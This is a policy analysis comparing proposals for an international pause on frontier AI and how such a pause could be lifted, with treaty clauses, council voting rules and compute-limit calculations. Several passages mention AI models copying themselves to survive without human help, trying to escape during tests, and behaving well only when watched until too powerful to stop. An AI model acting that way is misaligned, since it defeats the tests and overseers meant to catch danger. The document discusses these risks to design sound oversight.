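PauseAI (2024) would let an international agency approve large training runs and the release of models. It accepts that this could mean a permanent ban on the most powerful systems if nobody can solve the alignment problem. Its limit, which covers any general model more capable than GPT-4, is out of date. Developers have since released many stronger models, so the rule would now block new models weaker than those people already use.

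*A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, starts with national laws and institutions that should prevent anyone from building superintelligence "for the next 20 years". A second phase adds international institutions so that rivalry between states doesn't make the controls collapse. The 20 years is an estimate of how long the national measures would work. A government could use it as an end date, but reaching that date wouldn't show that AI had become safe.

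Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, list four possible conditions for lifting their halt:

- a field of alignment research with "a years-long track record" of solving problems
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a globally monitored project that would develop AI with due caution

World leaders could add other conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment. Inspectors could check the last two conditions fairly directly, and a survey could test the second. The track record is harder to check, because the agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Researchers could study existing models, but they couldn't show that their methods work on the stronger systems the decision is about.

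The fourth condition also implies that development would restart in one centralized project. PauseAI opposes such a project because it would create a single point of failure, and would discuss the idea only once a pause had ended the AI race.

MIRI's staff have helped with a second draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two drafts share many clauses but assign decisions to different councils. Scher and colleagues propose an executive council that starts with only the United States and China and decides by consensus. The *Tentative Draft* has a council of 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

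| Decision | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Change the limit on training | A technical body, subject to the council's veto | A majority of the council |
| Change the main text | Consensus of the council | Every member country, with no objections |
| Review the agreement | Every three years | Every three years |
| Leave the agreement | 12 months' notice, and surrender of AI chips | The same |

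The first draft would let China or the United States block a restart indefinitely, while the second would let any member block a change to the main text. If 100 countries joined and each had a 99% chance of accepting a change, independently of the others, all of them would accept it only 37% of the time. Under the second draft, though, a change recommended by the council takes effect unless a country rejects it within 90 days, so governments that don't care can stay silent.

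The 15-country council could raise the limit on training by a simple majority, which is much easier than changing the treaty. Exempting one kind of large training run would take a two-thirds vote. The difference is probably an oversight, since it makes loosening the rule for everyone easier than granting a single exception. Raising the limit would also allow training to resume in stages without amending the treaty's main text, unless someone objected that the higher limit defeated the treaty's purpose.

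Nearly all the stages that Scher and colleagues describe lead up to the halt. The United States and China start with declarations and hotlines, then share information about data centres and test ways of verifying a ban before signing the full agreement. In the fifth stage, the world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous. The sixth stage, the safe introduction of superintelligence, is described in one sentence. An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is no more specific. It describes a restriction that would last until "experts and policymakers are confident" that developers can proceed safely.

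### Waiting for a warning sign

Conditions can also decide when a pause begins. In the 2023 debate, one participant argued that governments should require a halt when a model shows a dangerous ability in standard tests, rather than ban everything above a fixed amount of computing power. For example, a developer might have to stop once its model could do 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself and surviving without human help, with 80% reliability. The developer could continue once it had shown that the danger wouldn't arise.

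The usual argument for a later pause is that researchers would have better models to study. This participant thought a later pause might also last longer, because people would be more willing to stop once they had seen the danger. It would also be easier to introduce, since no company would have to give up something it was already doing.

A reader objected that the cost of stopping will rise too. If each fivefold increase in scale automates another 1–7% of the economy, a month's delay becomes very expensive, and by then the race may be fiercer. The participant replied that fear of danger usually moves governments more than lost growth does, as it did in the Covid lockdowns, but worried that governments might come to see AI as vital to national security. Neither had evidence on whether fear of AI or the cost of stopping will grow faster.

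Scher and colleagues raise the more basic objection that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. If developers stop too late, the dangerous model already exists, and governments must control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which requires more intrusive inspections. More chips will also have spread around the world by then, and some may be in secret facilities.

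The events of 2026 support this objection. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no indication of how badly its models would behave that summer. If future tests are no better, a pause triggered by a failed test could start too late, so the threshold would have to leave a wide margin for error.

Someone must also run the tests. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four arrangements for AI companies:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under pressure from the public.
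- Developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests everyone's models, and all the developers pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

The shared auditor comes closest to a judge who could also decide when to restart. But an agreement between competitors to pause together might break antitrust law. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes a treaty under which countries would pause when official AI safety institutes found that the risks had become unacceptable. The same institutes could presumably decide when the risks had become acceptable again, which would at least leave both decisions to people who do this work every day.

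### Permission for each new level

Carlsmith prefers an arrangement in which restraint applies again at every new level of capability. Before building each new generation, a developer would have to show that doing so is safe enough. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause in which researchers solve the problem, followed by a return to the old race.

The judge might accept weaker evidence if illegal projects were catching up, because holding back careful developers would no longer keep dangerous AI out of the world. Like Bostrom's testing rule, an adjustable standard makes each decision depend on what people know at the time.

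Carlsmith thinks greenlighting within one country could work much as it does for aircraft. A company would submit a safety case to a regulator that builds no AI itself. OpenAI's internal safety cases have no such outside judge. The regulator's staff would see the company's secret methods but keep them from its competitors. Companies could keep competing, but starting the next step without approval would be illegal.

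The arrangement is much harder between rival countries. Suppose an American company wants to train a new model and has to convince an international body that this is safe. The evidence would include the company's best algorithms. If some of the body's staff came from China, or secretly worked for it, the American government would assume that the algorithms would reach Beijing. Any secret Chinese project could then use them to advance faster, so checking one training run would shorten how long the agreement could last.

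The two MIRI drafts differ on who may see the information countries submit. Under the treaty from If Anyone Builds It, a country must hand over all its training code before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and give inspectors supervised access to the data. The agency would keep this information secret unless it found a violation. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the technical body passes everything it receives to both the American and the Chinese governments. That helps each government check that the other isn't cheating, but would also give it the other's safety cases.

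Scher and colleagues' proposal would avoid most of the problem during the halt. It would ban research on better algorithms and restrict medium-sized training runs to approved methods, so developers would have few new secrets to protect. The problem would return as soon as somebody needed a new method to make a stronger system safe.

Carlsmith considers several ways around this problem. Countries could share their methods openly, but the leading country would have to give up its advantage, and its security agencies would probably refuse. Countries could instead have AI systems examine the evidence and report only a verdict, or find judges that both sides regard as neutral. One country could also impose limits on its rivals without letting them take part in the decisions. That would protect its secrets, but Carlsmith worries that it would concentrate a dangerous amount of power.

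Having an AI system do the judging seems the most promising of these options for a long agreement, but both countries would have to trust that system. They may not need it for the first few steps. A developer could restart by using more computing power with methods that both sides already know, which would reveal almost nothing new. Real secrets would come up only later, when the two countries had some experience of working together.

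### How a gradual restart could work

PauseAI quotes Belrose's warning about what happens if a pause ends all at once. If graphics chips kept improving at their 2006–2021 rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years. PauseAI would also pause relevant hardware research, and would not allow a restart until people know how to build safe AI. This is only a partial answer, because a method that works on today's systems could fail on far more capable ones.

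Governments could deal with the overhang by limiting effective compute after the pause and raising the limit gradually. Suppose a pause lasts two years and algorithms become six times as efficient each year, so that developers could use 36 times as much effective compute at the end. On the first day, the limit stays at the level of the best system from before the pause. It then rises 12-fold a year, while the amount that developers could use without a limit keeps growing sixfold. The gap halves every year, and it closes after

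t = ln(36) / ln(12/6) = 5.2 years

With the limit, developers take about 17 months to reach the full 36-fold increase, which they could otherwise use immediately. AI then improves at about three-quarters of its pre-pause speed, measured on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues.

The time needed depends heavily on both rates. The second rate also changes the overhang in the table, because a two-year pause builds up a ninefold gap at threefold annual growth and a hundredfold gap at tenfold annual growth.

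| Yearly rise in the limit | Potential grows 3 times a year | 6 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.2 years | 12.5 years | Never |
| 12 times | 1.6 years | 5.2 years | 25 years |
| 24 times | 1.1 years | 2.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 36 times | 0.9 years | 2.0 years | 3.6 years |

A limit that rises 12-fold a year is a sensible transition only if governments also control the supply of chips. If better chips and higher spending kept raising computing power almost fourfold a year, and algorithms kept improving sixfold, potential effective computing power would grow more than 20-fold a year and the limit would never catch up.

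In practice, the limit would probably rise in steps. If it grew about 3.5-fold every six months, each step would add a fifth of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Developers would build and test a system at the new level, and the limit would rise again only if the system passed. Each failed test would hold the limit in place for six months while algorithms kept improving, adding 1.8 years to the transition. If systems failed more than about 28% of the tests, the gap would never close.

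#### What inspectors would have to measure

Inspectors can count the operations in a training run, but effective compute also depends on how good the algorithms are. If the largest run before the pause used 10²⁶ operations, the limit would start 36 times lower, at about 2.8 × 10²⁴, and double every year.

That figure is right only if algorithms improved sixfold a year. If they improved tenfold, the first legal run would already use 2.8 times as much effective compute as the old record, and after a year the limit would allow 56 times the old record instead of the planned 12. If they improved only threefold, the first run would use a quarter of the old record's effective compute, and developers would complain that the pause hadn't really ended.

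To avoid such errors, inspectors would have to measure the efficiency of each developer's current methods. They could train small models with those methods and compare the scores with older ones. But some improvements work much better in large models than in small ones, so even a careful test could miss part of the jump. Developers would also have to show inspectors their methods, and Carlsmith expects rival countries to refuse this.

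Inspectors would also need to find hidden chips. At the end of the pause, a secret project with a tenth of the old leader's computing power could use 3.6 times as much effective compute as the limit allowed. Law-abiding developers would stay behind it for the first 1.8 years. To prevent this, before the transition began, inspectors would have to find every project with more than a thirty-sixth of the old leader's computing power.

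Each step in lifting a pause needs a test of how dangerous a system is as well as a measurement of its size. A system trained with little computing power may be more capable than its training suggests if it can think for a long time before it answers. The tests would have to cover models as people use them, including any tools and extra thinking time.

A long supervised slowdown, like the one in the AI Futures Project's plan, would avoid much of the overhang, but it would need the same measurements.

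### Clauses for ending or leaving an agreement

A *sunset clause* ends an agreement on a set date unless the members renew it. Carlsmith mentions such clauses as a way to stop an international AI regulator from keeping its power forever. They are the most direct protection against a permanent ban, but they make the agreement more likely to collapse.

Suppose two countries review a pause every three years, and at each review each of them has a 10% chance of wanting to end it. If both must agree to renew the pause, it has only a 43% chance of surviving four reviews. If both must agree to end it, it has a 96% chance. The two governments are equally keen on the pause in both cases, and only the rule is different. (The calculation assumes that they decide independently and that neither cheats or withdraws.)

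With automatic renewal, the pause continues unless somebody objects. If one objection is enough to end it, automatic renewal is hardly safer than a sunset clause, though the pause would survive a missed deadline or a deadlocked parliament. If all members must object, it works like a treaty with no end date. Both MIRI drafts have unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. The whaling commission also had a review date, and the ban outlasted it by decades, so a required review is weak protection against permanence. Scher and colleagues say that three years may be too long for such a fast-changing field. At sixfold yearly progress, algorithms would become 216 times as efficient between reviews.

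A fallback limit could reduce both dangers. When the pause expired, the rules would stay in force, but the limit on training would start to rise slowly, as in the example above, unless the members agreed to hold it in place. A deadlock would then lead to a gradual restart rather than a permanent halt or a sudden race.

This has two weaknesses. The limit would rise even if safety research had made no progress, so members would still need a quick way to stop the increase after a bad test result. Inspections would also have to continue after the pause ended, and a country that wanted to race could throw the inspectors out.

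#### Leaving early

Exit clauses are supposed to slow such a country down. Both drafts let a country leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, a phrase they take from arms control treaties. The country must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days in the treaty banning chemical weapons. During that year it must either destroy its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment or remove them from its territory.

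Requiring a departing country to surrender its chips matters more than requiring it to give notice. According to Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete a training run at the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. At the same speed, a run of 10²⁶ would take 12 days. A country that left with its chips could within two weeks train a model as large as any from before the pause.

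However, a country that leaves because it wants to race has little reason to give up its chips first. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The drafts rely on force to stop such a country. Other members could sabotage or bomb its AI facilities if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. The exit clause therefore gives nobody a legal way to resume development, even if the country leaving has good evidence that its AI is safe. The clause makes the pause less likely to collapse, but more likely to become permanent or lead to war.

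Scher and colleagues suggest other ways to make leaving harder. The United States and China could each install switches that can permanently shut off the other's clusters, or new chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working. They also consider destroying the existing chips and factories, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer to keep the chips so that people can still use today's AI. Destroying them would protect best against a sudden breakout, but it would also mean that a controlled restart took years.

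Permission that expires seems better than a switch that disables chips permanently. If the two countries fell out, both would lose the use of their chips until they reached a new agreement, but the chips would remain intact. However, one country might threaten to withhold approval to win concessions in an unrelated dispute, and its rival would be unwise to run hospitals or power stations on chips that depended on that approval.

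### Whether to promise a restart

PauseAI thinks the way to prevent a permanent taboo on AI is to say clearly when development should resume. Bostrom doubts that anyone can write sensible criteria precisely enough. The texts written so far support him. Scher and colleagues, who have written the most detailed agreement, say the exact conditions for lifting the pause remain open to debate.

A condition for allowing the next step is easier to write than one for allowing superintelligence. An agency could require, for example, that a slightly larger model not try to escape during tests designed by outsiders, and that its owner be able to shut it down within a minute. This wouldn't prove that much stronger systems were safe, but the agency would not be approving those yet. The approach fails if a system learns to behave well only when watched, because it could then keep passing tests until it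 was too powerful to stop.

Conversely, any promise of a restart may invite pressure to restart too soon. Companies that expect to train again in two years will keep their chips, researchers and lobbyists ready. They can also apply repeatedly. If the judge wrongly approves an unsafe system 5% of the time, a developer that tries every three months has a 34% chance of getting one approved within two years, assuming the decisions are independent. The agency could reduce this risk by refusing to review a rejected system again until its developer had fixed the fault and provided new evidence.

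Some advocates prefer a pause with no commitment to lift it. Carlsmith concedes that a plan to shut everything down is simpler and might suit many of the people whose support it would need, but he expects plans with no route to a restart to be harder to pass. Such plans would also leave governments unprepared if the pause broke down, because nobody would have built the tests or trained the inspectors.

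Scher and colleagues require consensus before anyone relaxes their agreement, so that it can resist short-term pressure. They would design it for a long halt even if leaders later decided that a shorter one was enough. Carlsmith wants the standard for lifting a pause to respond to events, including how close illegal projects are to catching up. A fixed standard is harder to weaken but may become absurdly strict as those projects catch up. Companies and politicians can dispute a flexible standard at every review.

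The better choice depends on who is judging. When the AI companies judged themselves in 2026, they restarted within weeks, so they need fixed standards and an outside judge. A council in which every member has a veto is more likely to do nothing, as the whaling commission did after its scientists had produced a safe method. Such a council needs deadlines, and a limit that rises when its members can't agree. The treaty from If Anyone Builds It applies this kind of deadline on a small scale. A medium-sized training run counts as approved if the agency doesn't answer within 30 days, but the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes.
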